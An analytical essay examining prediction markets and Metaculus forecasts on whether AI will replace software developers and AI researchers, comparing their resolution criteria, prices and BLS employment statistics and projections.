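Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* lets traders bet separately on several predictions from the same scenario. One is that AIs "can do everything taught by a CS degree". Traders gave this a 45% chance on 13 October 2025 and a 48% chance on both 23 February and 7 March 2026, the date of the latest copy of the page.

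The creator had promised to avoid predictions that nobody could resolve accurately. This one seems at least roughly checkable, since lecturers at a good university could mark an AI's work on their course's exams and programming projects. A trader asked how the creator would evaluate the claim and why it wasn't already true. In August 2025 the creator answered that the option would resolve as Yes if there was an "established consensus" by the end of 2026 that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer.

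This made a Yes much harder to reach. A degree doesn't teach people how to work with a particular company's managers and old code, which is why new graduates need so much help. An AI might also be able to replace a junior engineer long before most people agreed that it could. In 2025, the creator described the evidence as highly contested.

A consensus by December 2026 looks unlikely. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What percentage of developers in 2026 will believe that AI will eventually* was that 17.8% of developers would expect AI ever to fully replace human developers. The two questions aren't equivalent, because some of the remaining developers may think that AI can replace only juniors. Still, it would be hard to call it a consensus if most developers, who know the job best, rejected full replacement and disagreed about whether AI can replace juniors. The price of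 48% makes more sense if many traders were betting on the option's title or expected the creator to be lenient.

### One company's engineers

Manifold's *Will the first AI model that saturates Humanity's Last Exam be employable* concerns a more specific job, that of an engineer at ZeroPath, the company of the market's creator, MilfordHammerschmidt. The market covers the first model to score at least 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. MilfordHammerschmidt will judge whether ZeroPath could save time and money by using that model to replace one of its engineers or to do the same work with fewer people. The criteria include sample tasks, such as fixing an error flagged by the company's monitoring service or moving a data store from one cloud provider to another.

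In March 2025 the question's creator announced that "fewer people" would mean 60% of the original team. On a team of ten, the model would have to do the work of four engineers, although the original wording mentioned replacing one. The creator worried that ordinary developer tools might shrink the team a little without being anything like an independent worker.

AdamK, who had placed an order to buy Yes shares in this market, objected that 20 traders had already bet 6,000 mana on the earlier wording. He added that a company whose engineers became more productive might take on more work and keep them all. The creator relented and changed the figure to 80%, which on a team of ten is two engineers.

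A third trader, pietrokc, thought the market no longer measured whether AI could do an engineer's job, only whether it could save an engineer's worth of labour. pietrokc argued that in a team of eight or more, driving to work instead of walking or taking the bus saves at least eight hours a day in total, so by this measure a car is equivalent to a software engineer. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the sample tasks are all engineering. But a tool that only speeds up typing could still let eight people do the work of ten without doing an engineer's job itself.

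The market stood at 81% on 9 May 2026, with 77 traders. By then the creator, who judges the question and had promised not to bet on it, had told AdamK that a Yes was very likely, though "not today". The 81% therefore mostly reflects what the creator had already said publicly, rather than a collective estimate of what AI can do.

### Attempts at clearer wording

Creators could avoid much of this by using a test, but automatic tests of finished code don't measure the work of delegating to an AI, which a human judge can consider. Vluzko based the ruling on whether delegating to Claude Code was worth the trouble, which depends on how long the instructions take to write and how closely someone has to check the code. A trader on Manifold's *Could most developers stop coding in 24 months?* similarly argued that a skilled programmer can often write a few lines faster than they can explain them to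 an AI.

That market began with two undefined words in its title. After traders commented, the creator proposed that "most" mean more than half of the people who write code for a living, and that "could" mean they would be more effective if they stopped completely. The first definition helps, but the second depends on how well people would do under conditions they haven't tried, so the creator would still have to guess. Another trader opened a rival market about developers at Amazon Web Services, hoping it would be more objective.

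Manifold's *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* requires an AI to write at least 99% of the code for an app that attracts 100,000 users, 10,000 who pay $1 each, or 1,000 who pay $10 each. People may only request changes, do up to 10% of the other work, and handle tasks that an AI isn't allowed to do, such as setting up legal ownership. On 2 November 2025, the market probability of this happening by the end of the year was 29%. The user thresholds rule out toy programs that nobody wants, but an excellent app could miss them because of poor marketing, and outsiders would have to trust the owner's account of who wrote the code.

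The busiest market in this group, with 194 traders, was Manifold's *Will some U.S. software engineers be negatively affected financially due to AI*. It required three articles from reputable news organisations reporting that some American engineers had lost income, job security or hiring prospects because of AI. The creator resolved it as Yes on 1 January 2026. It was easy to settle because "some" engineers could be a handful, and the news reports counted whether or not they were right. One trader complained that the title and the description didn't match.

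The job may also change before the deadline. If programmers mainly supervise AI agents in 2030, a judge has to decide whether "programmer" still means someone who writes code. Vluzko fixed the meaning in advance in two later markets. Manifold's *AI for AI 2*, on senior machine-learning engineers, refers to the technical part of the job as it was in 2024. *Benchmark Gap #9* measures the time between an AI beating the hardest software-engineering benchmarks of 2025 and companies no longer hiring people to do software engineering as it was understood then. It can resolve even if everyone is still called a software engineer but manages AI instead. On 6 December 2025 the expected gap was 8.1 years, with a 45% chance of more than ten, but only five people had traded.

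## Questions on how many programmers will have jobs

Official job counts can settle a question without relying on its writer's judgment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of software developers every year, so a forecaster who expects it to fall doesn't also have to predict a market creator's opinion of Claude Code. Metaculus used these estimates for the job questions in its Labor Automation Tournament, which opened in spring 2026.

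### The Labor Automation Tournament

The tournament has 93 questions on American jobs, pay, education and use of AI, and Metaculus's jobs hub publishes the combined forecasts. Metaculus offers $35,000 in prizes: $5,000 for comments posted before September 2026, $10,000 for accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 for accuracy on those that close later. Winners of the largest prize must wait until 2036, which makes it a weak incentive.

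Metaculus also pays five Pro Forecasters to take part. It chooses its Pros from users with top scores on at least 75 settled questions and a history of clear comments. According to a comment on the newsletter Empiricrafting, they are in the top 0.2% of the site's users. Their forecasts go into the same community prediction as everyone else's, and Pros make up about one in ten forecasters on the developer questions.

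The employment questions resolve to the percentage change in the annual OEWS job count from its 2025 level, which was 1,687,890 software developers according to WageDex, a site that republishes BLS data. OEWS counts only employees, so a developer who leaves a company to build and sell her own apps with AI drops out of the count. Comments on Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* give a rise in self-employment as one reason to forecast a lower number.

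Another risk is that BLS will change its occupational categories. The current list dates from 2018, and the US government plans a new edition for 2028. Metaculus will use a crosswalk, a table that matches new categories to old ones, to keep its questions tied to the 2025 categories. Suppose BLS creates a category of "AI software engineers" with 300,000 workers, two-thirds of whom would have counted as software developers under the old list. Metaculus would add 200,000 back to the developer count. Without this rule, the reclassification would look like a loss of 200,000 developer jobs. But crosswalks often list only which categories correspond, not how many workers belong in each, so the administrators might have to estimate the two-thirds themselves.

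BLS advises caution about using OEWS to measure trends, partly because each year's estimate pools survey responses from three years. A sudden wave of layoffs would therefore appear in the figures gradually.

### Forecasts for software developers

The table compares two copies of the dashboard on which Metaculus publishes statistics about the forecasts. All figures are percentage changes from 2025.

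| | 5 June 2026: median | Middle half | Forecasters | 18 October 2026: median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 2027 | −0.97 | −7.44 to +4.35 | 41 | −1.14 | −5.42 to +2.65 | 38 |
| Jobs, 2030 | −7.85 | −24.49 to +9.65 | 42 | −6.59 | −20.40 to +6.49 | 41 |
| Jobs, 2035 | −8.11 | −35.02 to +25.30 | 42 | −10.97 | −31.11 to +6.22 | 56 |
| Hourly wage, 2030 | +7.13 | −2.00 to +13.93 | 24 | +4.59 | −1.47 to +13.49 | 26 |
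| Hourly wage, 2035 | +13.25 | −4.34 to +25.56 | 24 | +13.08 | −0.36 to +28.29 | 33 |

On the WageDex count, the October median forecast for 2035 means about 185,000 fewer developers. The middle half ranges from a loss of about 525,000 to a gain of about 105,000, so many forecasters put substantial probability on growth.

The median forecast for 2035 moved by less than three percentage points between June and October, but the 75th percentile fell by nineteen. In June, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the number of developers would grow by more than a quarter. By October, they gave the same chance to growth of more than about 6%. Fourteen more people were forecasting by then, so new forecasters may explain much of the change.

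An earlier figure suggests even larger swings. After the first round of forecasting, Metaculus reported an average forecast fall of 17.2% by 2035 for the most exposed occupations, and named software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives as the three with the largest declines. The median forecasts for those three averaged a fall of 6.3% in June and 11.4% in October. AI news and changes in who was forecasting are likelier causes than annual job counts, which can't explain moves in both directions within about six months.

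The dashboard also shows how much forecasters disagree, using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one person's curve into the community's. For the question on developers in 2035, it averaged 13.3% of the question's range in October, down from 17.0% in June. On both dates that was the highest value for any question listed, so the wide middle half reflects opposing views as well as shared uncertainty.

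Even the Pros on Metaculus' *Software Developers* differ in emphasis. Nathan Metzger says software developers are first "on the chopping block" and have virtually no chance of legal protection. Adonis da Silva finds it plausible that AI will be excellent at software development within two years, but he doesn't think this would necessarily eliminate the jobs, and he doesn't rule out legal protection.

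### Fewer jobs and higher pay

In October the median forecast was that developers' hourly wages would rise by 13% by 2035. This figure is almost certainly adjusted for inflation, because the corresponding forecast for all US employees is a rise of 1.7% by 2030, which without an adjustment would mean a severe fall in what their pay can buy.

Wages can rise while employment falls because the wage figure covers only people who still have jobs. For example, if a company has five developers who earn $35, $45, $60, $70 and $85 an hour, their median wage is $60. If the company lays off the two lowest-paid developers, the median rises to $70, although nobody has had a raise. This could happen across the occupation if AI takes over junior work first. Metaculus notes that Stanford researchers see an effect of AI on early-career work, while the Budget Lab at Yale doesn't yet see strong signals.

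The remaining developers could also get real raises. Someone who supervises several AI agents may produce far more than a developer did in 2025, and employers may compete for people who do this well.

Multiplying the October medians for 2035 gives 0.890 × 1.131 = 1.007, which roughly implies that companies would pay developers the same total amount as in 2025, divided among 11% fewer people. But the two medians may not belong to the same scenario. A forecaster might expect high wages mainly if demand for software booms and employment grows, and low wages if AI replaces developers. Two separate questions can't show which combination of jobs and pay forecasters consider most likely.

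In Metaculus' *What will be the median annual wage for computer and mathematical occupations* (2023), eight forecasters gave a median of $113,900 for 2025, with a middle 50% range of $102,200 to $128,500. BLS has since put the May 2025 median for computer occupations, a slightly narrower group, at $109,470.

### The official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of software developers will grow 10%, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035 (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated August 2026). The 2025 figure is about 30,000 higher than the OEWS count, probably because the projections include self-employed people.

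The official BLS projection is 21 percentage points above Metaculus's October median. It was well inside the middle half of the forecast in June, but above that range by October. BLS expects companies to need developers for AI products, connected devices and security software.

The two numbers rest on different assumptions, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment in 2035 and technological progress at its historical pace, and doesn't try to anticipate recessions. BLS describes the result as a scenario, not a forecast, and warns that its methods are unlikely to work well if technology advances much faster than before.

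BLS could assume faster productivity growth, but because it also assumes full employment, a uniform increase across industries would raise output and leave its job projections unchanged. To project losses for developers, BLS would need to know where AI will raise productivity most. It says it has no data on this, and it adjusts its projections only where the evidence is convincing. A Metaculus forecaster can act on much weaker evidence. The gap between the two numbers therefore partly reflects a difference in method, and the official figure is not a prediction that AI won't affect developers' jobs.

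The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has become less optimistic about developer jobs. It projected growth of 17.9% for 2023–33, then 15.8% for 2024–34 (*Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*), and now 10% for 2025–35. The latest figure is still well above the 3.5% growth it projects for total US employment. In October, the median Metaculus forecast was that total employment would fall by 3.3%.

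### "Computer programmers" and "software developers"

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) treats computer programmers (15-1251) and software developers (15-1252) as separate occupations, although the terms are interchangeable in everyday speech. Developers analyse what users need, design the software and plan how its parts will work together. Programmers turn those designs into code, test it and fix faults. BLS's *Computer Programmers* notes that the duties overlap in some businesses, and many developers write code themselves.

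The official category of programmers is small and shrinking. It had 121,200 jobs in 2024, while developers had about 1.7 million in 2025. Median pay in May 2025 was $100,390 for programmers and $135,980 for developers. BLS projects a 7.3% fall in programmer jobs from 2025 to 2035, according to WageDex, alongside the 10% rise in developer jobs. A question about "programmers" can therefore have the opposite answer from one about "developers", even though most readers would think both words refer to the same people.

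This caused confusion on Manifold's *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%*, which has a deadline of 1 January 2032. One trader was puzzled by the official total because, he said, Microsoft alone had around that many programmers. He posted an explanation when he discovered the distinction, and another user replied that this was one reason the question was misleading.

The market's baseline is 147,400 programmers in 2022, so a 25% cut requires the count to fall to 110,550 or lower. Whether it has already fallen that far depends on which official series the market's creator uses.

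| Official figure | Programmers | Change from 147,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Projections series, 2024 | 121,200 | −17.8% |
| OEWS, 2024 | 109,870 | −25.5% |
| Projections series, forecast for 2034 | 113,900 | −22.7% |

The OEWS figure comes from *Computer Programmers*, a page on a careers site that republishes BLS data. It is just below the threshold, but it isn't comparable with the 2022 figure of 147,400, which comes from the projections series and includes self-employed people, whom OEWS leaves out. On a like-for-like comparison, employment had to fall by another 10,650 jobs after 2024 to reach the threshold.

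The market resolves Yes only if BLS or at least two credible outside sources also attribute the fall to AI automation. It resolves No if the main cause is something else, such as a recession, and N/A if the cause is unclear. These conditions make the question more relevant to AI, but they require the human judgement that official statistics were supposed to avoid. For example, two economists could blame AI while two others blame interest rates. The creator has also promised to resolve N/A if BLS abolishes the category without a direct equivalent, which could happen in the 2028 revision.

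The price was 38% in September 2024, with 19 traders, and 80% in Manifold's July 2025 copy, with 20. It was still 80% in the September 2025 copy. A group of traders this small can move a price a long way, but there had also been relevant news. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a 27.5% fall in computer-programming jobs, to their lowest level since 1980. Anyone who compared that percentage with the market's title might have thought the threshold had already been passed. But the article's count of programmers, about half of a peak above 700,000, is roughly three times either official figure for 2024. Its numbers must come from a different series, probably the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey by BLS and the Census Bureau.

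A probability of 80% seems too high because the question could resolve No in several ways. The employment condition looks fairly likely to be met, since even the cautious official projection comes close to it, but a Yes also requires that the category still exist and that the question's creator accept AI as the main cause.

### Other questions about employment

Manifold's *Will the number of people employed as software developers in the US* covers the larger occupation and resolves Yes if the number of developers falls by more than 15% from 2023 to 2028. In April 2025 it stood at 50%, with 54 traders. The market's creator wrote that many people had claimed AI coding tools would soon make developers obsolete, and quoted a 2021 count of 1,364,180 developers. By May 2025, the count was 24% higher.

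The later Metaculus forecasts make a 50% chance of a fall of more than 15% by 2028 look much too high. In October 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance of a fall greater than 5.4% by 2027, and a 25% chance of one greater than 20.4% by 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because Metaculus measures from 2025 and its forecasters had eighteen more months of evidence, but most of them didn't expect a fall nearly as fast as 15% by 2028.

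This market resolves N/A if BLS substantially changes its definition or method, and the creator decides what counts as substantial. Metaculus's crosswalk rule is better for a long-range question because a change in the list of occupations doesn't automatically cancel the question.

In June 2025, the journalist Christopher Wink bet the venture capitalist Brian Brackeen a cheesesteak that the United States would have more software developers a year later. Wink (2025), in *Will There Be More Software Developers in the U.S. Next Year?*, admitted that the data strongly supported Brackeen's side. ShuckleLord turned the bet into a Manifold market, *Will there be more software developers employed in the United States*. Its price rose from 49% in July 2025 to 59% in December and 69% in May 2026, with 23 traders.

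ShuckleLord's criteria compare June 2026 with June 2025 and allow either OEWS or the CPS. OEWS produces one estimate a year, for May, so it can't provide a June-to-June comparison. The CPS is monthly, and the criteria give it priority if the OEWS data arrive too late. But its sample includes relatively few people from any one occupation, so a small rise or fall in the number of developers could easily be sampling error. The market's resolution therefore depends partly on which official source the creator chooses and on noise in that source.

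The data problem is worse for the whole world, because no world statistical office counts programmers as BLS does and countries define them differently. In a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *What will be the global number of full time programmers* (2024), the median forecast from 16 forecasters was that the number in 2030 would be 91.5% of the 2024 number. The middle half ran from 56.9% to 121.7%, and the forecasters gave a 10% chance of more than 150%. A private estimate could resolve the question, but a change in its method might shift the total by more than the forecast fall of 8.5%. The scheduled resolution date is 31 December 2029, a day before 2030 begins, though that date isn't binding.

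Unemployment is another possible measure. Manifold's *Will the unemployment rate for software engineers exceed 6%*, which had 12 traders, resolved No in December 2025. An AI-generated report posted under the market gave a rate of 3.9% through September for computer and mathematical occupations. That group also includes support staff, data scientists and statisticians, so unemployment among software engineers could rise considerably without changing the group's rate much. An unemployment rate also misses developers who give up looking for work or take jobs in other fields.

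### Questions settled by polls

One question in the Labor Automation Tournament is about the share of US workers who say in polls that they use AI every day, which was 15% in May 2026. The median forecasts in October were 53% for 2030 and 66% for 2035. Forecasters on the hub pointed out that people may think only of chatbots when they answer, and not realise that other software they use contains AI. The reported share could then rise because people had learned to recognise AI, or stay low even though they used it all day.

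A developer survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains and a 2026 poll by the economist Robin Hanson on hours of AI tool use have similar limits as evidence about jobs. A developer who uses an AI tool for thirty hours a week may be close to losing her job or more valuable than ever. Surveys of developers also miss people who have already left the profession, unless the organisers seek them out.

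### Separating AI from other causes

The number of developers can fall for reasons unrelated to automation. Wink listed high interest rates, which had ended much speculative hiring by technology companies, and changes in government policy. A trader on ShuckleLord's market blamed a tax law. Many companies had also expanded during the pandemic, then cut back. Slashdot summarised these arguments in a 2025 story about programmers, but also quoted Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, who thought the rise in programmers' unemployment looked "at least partly" like an early effect of AI. The number of software developers had fallen by only 0.3% over the same period.

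Hiring figures look worse than employment figures. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US software-development postings in June 2026 were 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, despite a recent rebound, while postings for all jobs were at about their pre-pandemic level. Fewer postings make it harder for new graduates to start a career, but they don't mean that existing developers have lost their jobs. A company that stops hiring can keep almost the same number of developers for years if few leave.

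Automation can also advance without reducing employment. The arithmetic is simple:

number of developers = total software produced ÷ software produced per developer

The same productivity gain from AI can reduce or increase the number of developers, depending on how much more software customers want. Suppose AI lets each developer produce 50% more. If customers want only 30% more software, the number of developers falls to 1.3/1.5, or 87% of what it was. If lower prices and new products lead customers to want 80% more, the number rises to 1.8/1.5, or 120%.

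So far, demand for software has grown faster than output per developer. TPRI (2026), a technology-policy research group at Boston University, calculates that real output per US developer rose by 150% from 2003 to 2025, and that total output rose even more. The group also reports, in a summary on the Boston University site, that AI has accelerated output per developer, yet the US has added more than 400,000 developer jobs since ChatGPT launched in 2022. This is good evidence that productivity gains don't necessarily reduce jobs. It is weaker evidence about 2035, because earlier tools still needed a developer to use them. If AI can do a whole project alone, demand for software could grow without creating work for people.

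Metaculus tries to isolate AI's effect with conditional questions, which forecasters answer on the assumption that a particular thing happens. One assumes positive growth in real GDP, to remove recessions. Another assumes that AI benchmark results stagnate, leaving AI at about its 2026 level. Both concern total US employment. These were the medians on Metaculus on 18 October 2026:

| Change in total US employment from 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
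|---|---|---|
| No condition | −0.74% | −3.32% |
| Real GDP grows | −1.44% | −3.05% |
| AI benchmarks stagnate | −0.53% | −0.81% |

The fall forecast for 2035 barely shrinks when forecasters assume economic growth, so a recession is probably not their main fear. About three-quarters of the fall disappears when they assume stagnation in AI, which suggests that further AI progress is the main reason for the pessimistic long-range forecast. The remaining fall could include effects of AI that already exists. One Pro Forecaster expected those effects to be mostly "wide and shallow" if progress stopped, except in a few occupations that AI had already affected.

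The 2030 figures are harder to explain. Forecasted employment is lower if GDP grows than with no condition, although ruling out recessions should raise it. Perhaps forecasters think that growth makes an AI boom more likely, and that such a boom would destroy jobs. A simpler explanation is that different people answered the two questions, with 38 forecasters on the unconditional one and 29 on the one that assumed growth. Metaculus plans to compare the answers of a single group, probably its Pros.

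Even answers from the same people wouldn't fully isolate the effect of AI. If benchmark progress stopped, investors might abandon AI companies and cause a recession that reduced employment. The difference between the two forecasts would then understate how many jobs AI progress was expected to eliminate. The dashboard also has no conditional question about software developers, whose employment depends much more on technology investment than total employment does. A fall in their number by 2030 could come from AI doing their work or from investors deciding that AI wasn't worth the money.

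## Questions on AI doing an AI researcher's work

Most questions about AI doing AI research depend on the opinion of the person who wrote the question, a panel of judges or conference reviewers. Job counts can't settle them because the official US statistics have no separate occupation for AI researchers. The work they cover ranges from chores that a laboratory might give an intern to everything a researcher does.

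### Interns and senior engineers

Vluzko, who ruled against the entry-level coders in January 2026, had opened two Manifold markets on machine-learning engineering in June 2024. Machine-learning engineering is the programming and experimental work involved in training, testing and running AI models. *AI for AI 1* (2024) covers "intern-level" work, and the test is whether vluzko could use a model instead of hiring an intern. *AI for AI 2* covers the technical part of a senior engineer's job. Vluzko listed sample tasks for both.

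| | Intern | Senior engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Working from a research paper | Write a rough version that runs, bugs allowed | Implement, test and benchmark it, given only the paper |
| Experiments | Try different training settings, compare two models, plot the results | Write, test and debug the code for training on many machines |
| Speed | No performance work | Make a model train or run efficiently on particular hardware |
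| Many machines at once | Only if switching on one option is enough | Build and test the whole set-up |
| New ideas | None | Suggest and try small changes to existing algorithms |

The intern must also avoid elementary mistakes, such as testing a model on the examples it was trained on. An AI that occasionally made such mistakes would be a difficult case, because a person would have to check every experiment.

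Vluzko defined the senior standard as better than the engineers vluzko knew at ordinary machine-learning start-ups but worse than those at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. The AI doesn't have to give presentations or write long reports, but it must do the work itself, so a chatbot that talks a person through each step doesn't count. Neither market requires a substantially new algorithm. Like Metaculus's question on programs that program AIs, they mostly concern the ability to follow known designs.

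In July 2025, Manifold showed the intern option for 1 January 2025 as resolved No. The option for 1 January 2026 was at 75%, and those for the next three years were at 78%, 86% and 86%. A copy of the page stored in May 2026, more than four months after the 2026 option's date, still shows that option unresolved at 75%. But the number of traders (32) and the total traded (8,618 mana) are also the same as in July 2025. Either nobody bet for ten months or, more likely, the stored page is older than its date. The 75% is best treated as a forecast from 2025, not as evidence that vluzko was leaning towards Yes in 2026.

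Vluzko's No on entry-level coders is a better clue. That market also depended on whether an AI could stand in for a new hire, and it traded at a similar price (67%) in July 2025. But the intern's tasks are easier. The first draft can have bugs, the intern doesn't go back and forth with managers, and by the end of 2025 a coding agent could compare two models and plot the results. Traders would have expected a Yes if they relied on the task list, but might have expected a No if they relied on the phrase about hiring an intern.

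"Intern" has no agreed meaning outside this market either. When OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) put only a 43% chance on the announcement meeting a strict version of that milestone.

The prices in the senior market are very weak evidence. By April 2026, four people had traded a total of 201 mana, or about $2 at the rate Manifold used for charity donations in 2022. The prices implied a 50% chance of a senior-level AI by 1 January 2027 and a 72% chance by the start of 2028, the same as in May 2025, despite eleven months of new AI models. The options for January 2025 and January 2026 were still open, at 1% and 22%. Somebody confident that the 2026 option would resolve No could have bought No shares at about 0.78 mana each and made a 28% profit. Nobody did, perhaps because nobody was watching or because they doubted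 that vluzko would return to resolve it. One trader had already pointed out that the 2025 option could resolve No.

### Better than the average researcher

Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* requires an AI to be better than the average human AI researcher who doesn't use AI. The AI must be able to do everything such a researcher does, including thinking of research ideas, brainstorming with colleagues, writing and debugging code, reviewing other people's code, communicating results and writing papers.

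A trader, Noa Nabeshima, asked whether a specialised model would count if it could improve language models faster than people can, and whether AI research included interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The reply was that the AI must do the whole job but may do it in a single field, such as interpretability. That standard is considerably easier to meet than the question's title suggests. It is also hard to reconcile with the creator's statement that the question is another way of asking when general AI will arrive, because a system that did only interpretability research would be far from general.

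Another trader thought the brainstorming requirement was pointless. If someone asked an AI for a better algorithm and it produced a paper and a program that beat the best existing ones, the trader would call that better than human research, but it wouldn't meet the criteria. Judging by results would be easier, since other researchers could run the program. But this approach could reward an AI that tried a million small variations until one worked, and it would be a poor test of research that aims to explain something rather than raise a score.

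The human baseline will also get harder to establish. If nearly every researcher uses AI by 2029, the judge will have to imagine how well an average researcher would do without it. One participant, probably the creator, sold their shares and promised to stop betting because the resolution would be subjective.

The market's options are cumulative, so if a qualifying AI appears in 2028, every option from "before 2030" onwards resolves Yes. Subtracting each price from the next one gives the probability for the years in between.

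| Option | November 2025 | March 2026 | Years added by the option | Their probability, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 72% | 60% | Up to 2029 | 60% |
| Before 2035 | 76% | 69% | 2030–34 | 9% |
| Before 2040 | 84% | 84% | 2035–39 | 15% |
| Before 2050 | 85% | 85% | 2040–49 | 1% |
| Before 2070 | 88% | 88% | 2050–69 | 3% |
| Before 2100 | 91% | 91% | 2070–99 | 3% |

The first option is above 50%, so the median falls before 2030, but the prices alone can't narrow it down further. For a rough estimate, the 60% can be spread evenly over the about 45 months between the March copy and the end of 2029. The probability then reaches 50% after five-sixths of that time, around May 2029. The same method gives September 2028 for the November prices. Both dates would be later if traders thought 2029 was much more likely than the years before it.

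The eight-month delay is weak evidence of a considered change of mind, because only two people joined between the copies and traders bet only 200 to 300 mana in total. They also left the later options alone, which resulted in a 15% chance for 2035–39 and 1% for the whole of the 2040s, a forecast that is hard to justify. Each option has its own price, so a trader who becomes more pessimistic about 2030 has to place further bets to keep the remaining dates consistent. Metaculus avoids this problem because each forecaster enters a single curve.

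### Ten papers out of twenty

A panel of three judges will settle Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* because its creator has bet $1,000 on No against Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara. The creator also trades in the market. The judges will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026, and the market resolves Yes if they decide that at least ten were mostly the work of an AI agent.

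A paper qualifies only if a person gave the agent a single broad goal and the agent did everything else, from reading the literature and forming a hypothesis to running the experiments and writing up the findings. The person may approve, reject or slightly redirect the work at natural stopping points. The main test is whether everything the person contributed would fit into fewer than ten short instructions.

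In the creator's example of a Yes, somebody tells an agent to investigate how a certain type of model's performance on coding tasks improves with size, and walks away. Hours later the agent returns with results and a draft, the person suggests trying mathematics too, and the agent carries on. A researcher who uses Claude Code all day but keeps catching errors and redesigning experiments would count as a No, even if the AI did 80% of the typing.

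The price was 11% in March 2026, with 25 traders. This was the estimated chance that at least ten of the 20 papers would qualify, not the share of papers expected to qualify. If each paper independently had a 35% chance, seven would qualify on average, and the chance of ten or more would be about 12%. So the price is compatible with traders expecting agents to produce about a third of the leading papers nearly alone. But the papers wouldn't be independent in practice, since one much better agent could change how all of them were made. The traders may instead have expected very few papers to qualify and allowed for a small chance of a sudden advance.

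Jaff must have strongly disagreed with the 11% probability. At that probability, the No side of an even $1,000 bet has an expected profit of $780 (0.89 × $1,000 − 0.11 × $1,000). Someone would normally take the Yes side only if they thought the chance was above 50%, though a founder might also want the publicity.

The three-judge panel prevents the creator from ruling on their own bet and keeps one eccentric opinion from deciding the outcome. In March 2026, however, the list of judges had only one name, SemioticRivalry. The criteria also don't explain how to choose the top 20 papers. Citations would be a poor guide for papers only a few months old, and a panel that preferred papers from famous laboratories might pick quite different work from one that relied on conference awards.

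A larger problem is that published papers rarely include a record of every instruction the researchers gave their AI. Having three judges doesn't help if they all lack this information, so they would have to ask the researchers. Academics might understate the agent's part to protect their reputations, while a company selling research agents would have an incentive to overstate it.

The title is also misleading about timing. It refers to June, but papers published in December 2026 describe work that researchers did that autumn or earlier, so an agent released in early 2027 can't affect the answer.

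Manifold's *7. Major progress will be made on building AI systems* copies a prediction for 2025 that Rob Toews made in Forbes, about AI systems that can build better AI systems on their own. The market resolves to whatever Toews says when he reviews his predictions, so its creator doesn't decide the outcome and can bet freely. But Toews is judging his own prediction, and "major progress" leaves him a lot of discretion. In January 2025 the market had 13 traders and a price of 50%, about what one would expect if nobody knew how strict he would be.

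### The AI 2027 tournament

In June 2025, Metaculus opened a series of questions based on *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the Manifold market on whether AI will surpass all living programmers. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced that the questions would cover AI's capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. *AI 2027*, whose authors advised Metaculus on the questions, predicted that AI agents would begin automating AI research in 2027.

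AI 2027's argument depends on two milestones. The first is a "superhuman coder", which its *Takeoff Forecast* defines as an AI that can do the best human coder's job on the tasks involved in AI research, faster than the human and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The second is a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the best human AI researcher's whole job under the same speed and cost conditions. Manifold's market on the scenario covers a nearly opposite set of tasks, because its creator exempted technical work specific to AI research.

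The forecast also gives each milestone a multiplier, the speed of progress in AI algorithms compared with what humans would achieve alone. It is 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman researcher. The arithmetic goes as follows:

1. Apart from a 15% chance that both milestones arrive together, the forecast has a median of four years for humans working alone to get from the first to the second.
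2. At five times the speed, four years of work takes about ten months. At 25 times, it takes about two.
3. If the coder arrives in March 2027, the projected date for the researcher is July 2027. This is a gap of four months, between the two figures, as it should be if research speeds up along the way.

After that, the forecast estimates that reaching a superintelligent researcher would take 19 years of human-only work, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. At 25 times the speed, that range becomes about one month to 15 years. The multipliers make the projected dates look much more precise than the underlying estimates.

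Not everyone who contributed forecasts expected the sequence to begin in 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) includes estimates of when a superhuman coder will arrive, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. The forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, according to a disclaimer added in December 2025.

A multiplier would be very hard to use in a forecasting question because, once a company uses AI throughout its research, nobody can observe how fast its staff would have progressed without it. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided this problem by comparing future progress with past progress. In a survey, it asked eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, to estimate the chance that "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did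 in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier pace.

Effective compute is a single measure of the gains from larger computers and better algorithms. If a new model is as capable as an old one would have been with 100 times the computing power, effective compute has grown a hundredfold. Because growth compounds, the condition is stricter than "three times" may sound. At a hypothetical rate of tenfold a year, effective compute would grow a millionfold in six years. Reaching the same total in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

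METR's wording makes the comparison clear but doesn't isolate AI's contribution to research, because a huge increase in spending on chips would also raise effective compute. The faster period would have to begin by the start of 2027 to finish before 2029, so a surge that began in mid-2027, soon after the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario, would be too late.

### A research benchmark as a substitute

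Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) has a more easily measured outcome. It opened the day before Metaculus announced the tournament and is probably part of it. The question concerns RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research engineering. On each task, the AI gets a working program and tries to improve its result. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting program, and 1 matches an expert's prepared solution. Manifold gives 0.98 as the average for METR's best group of human testers, so 1.5 would be well above a typical expert's score. The AI may have any time budget between 8 and 32 hours.

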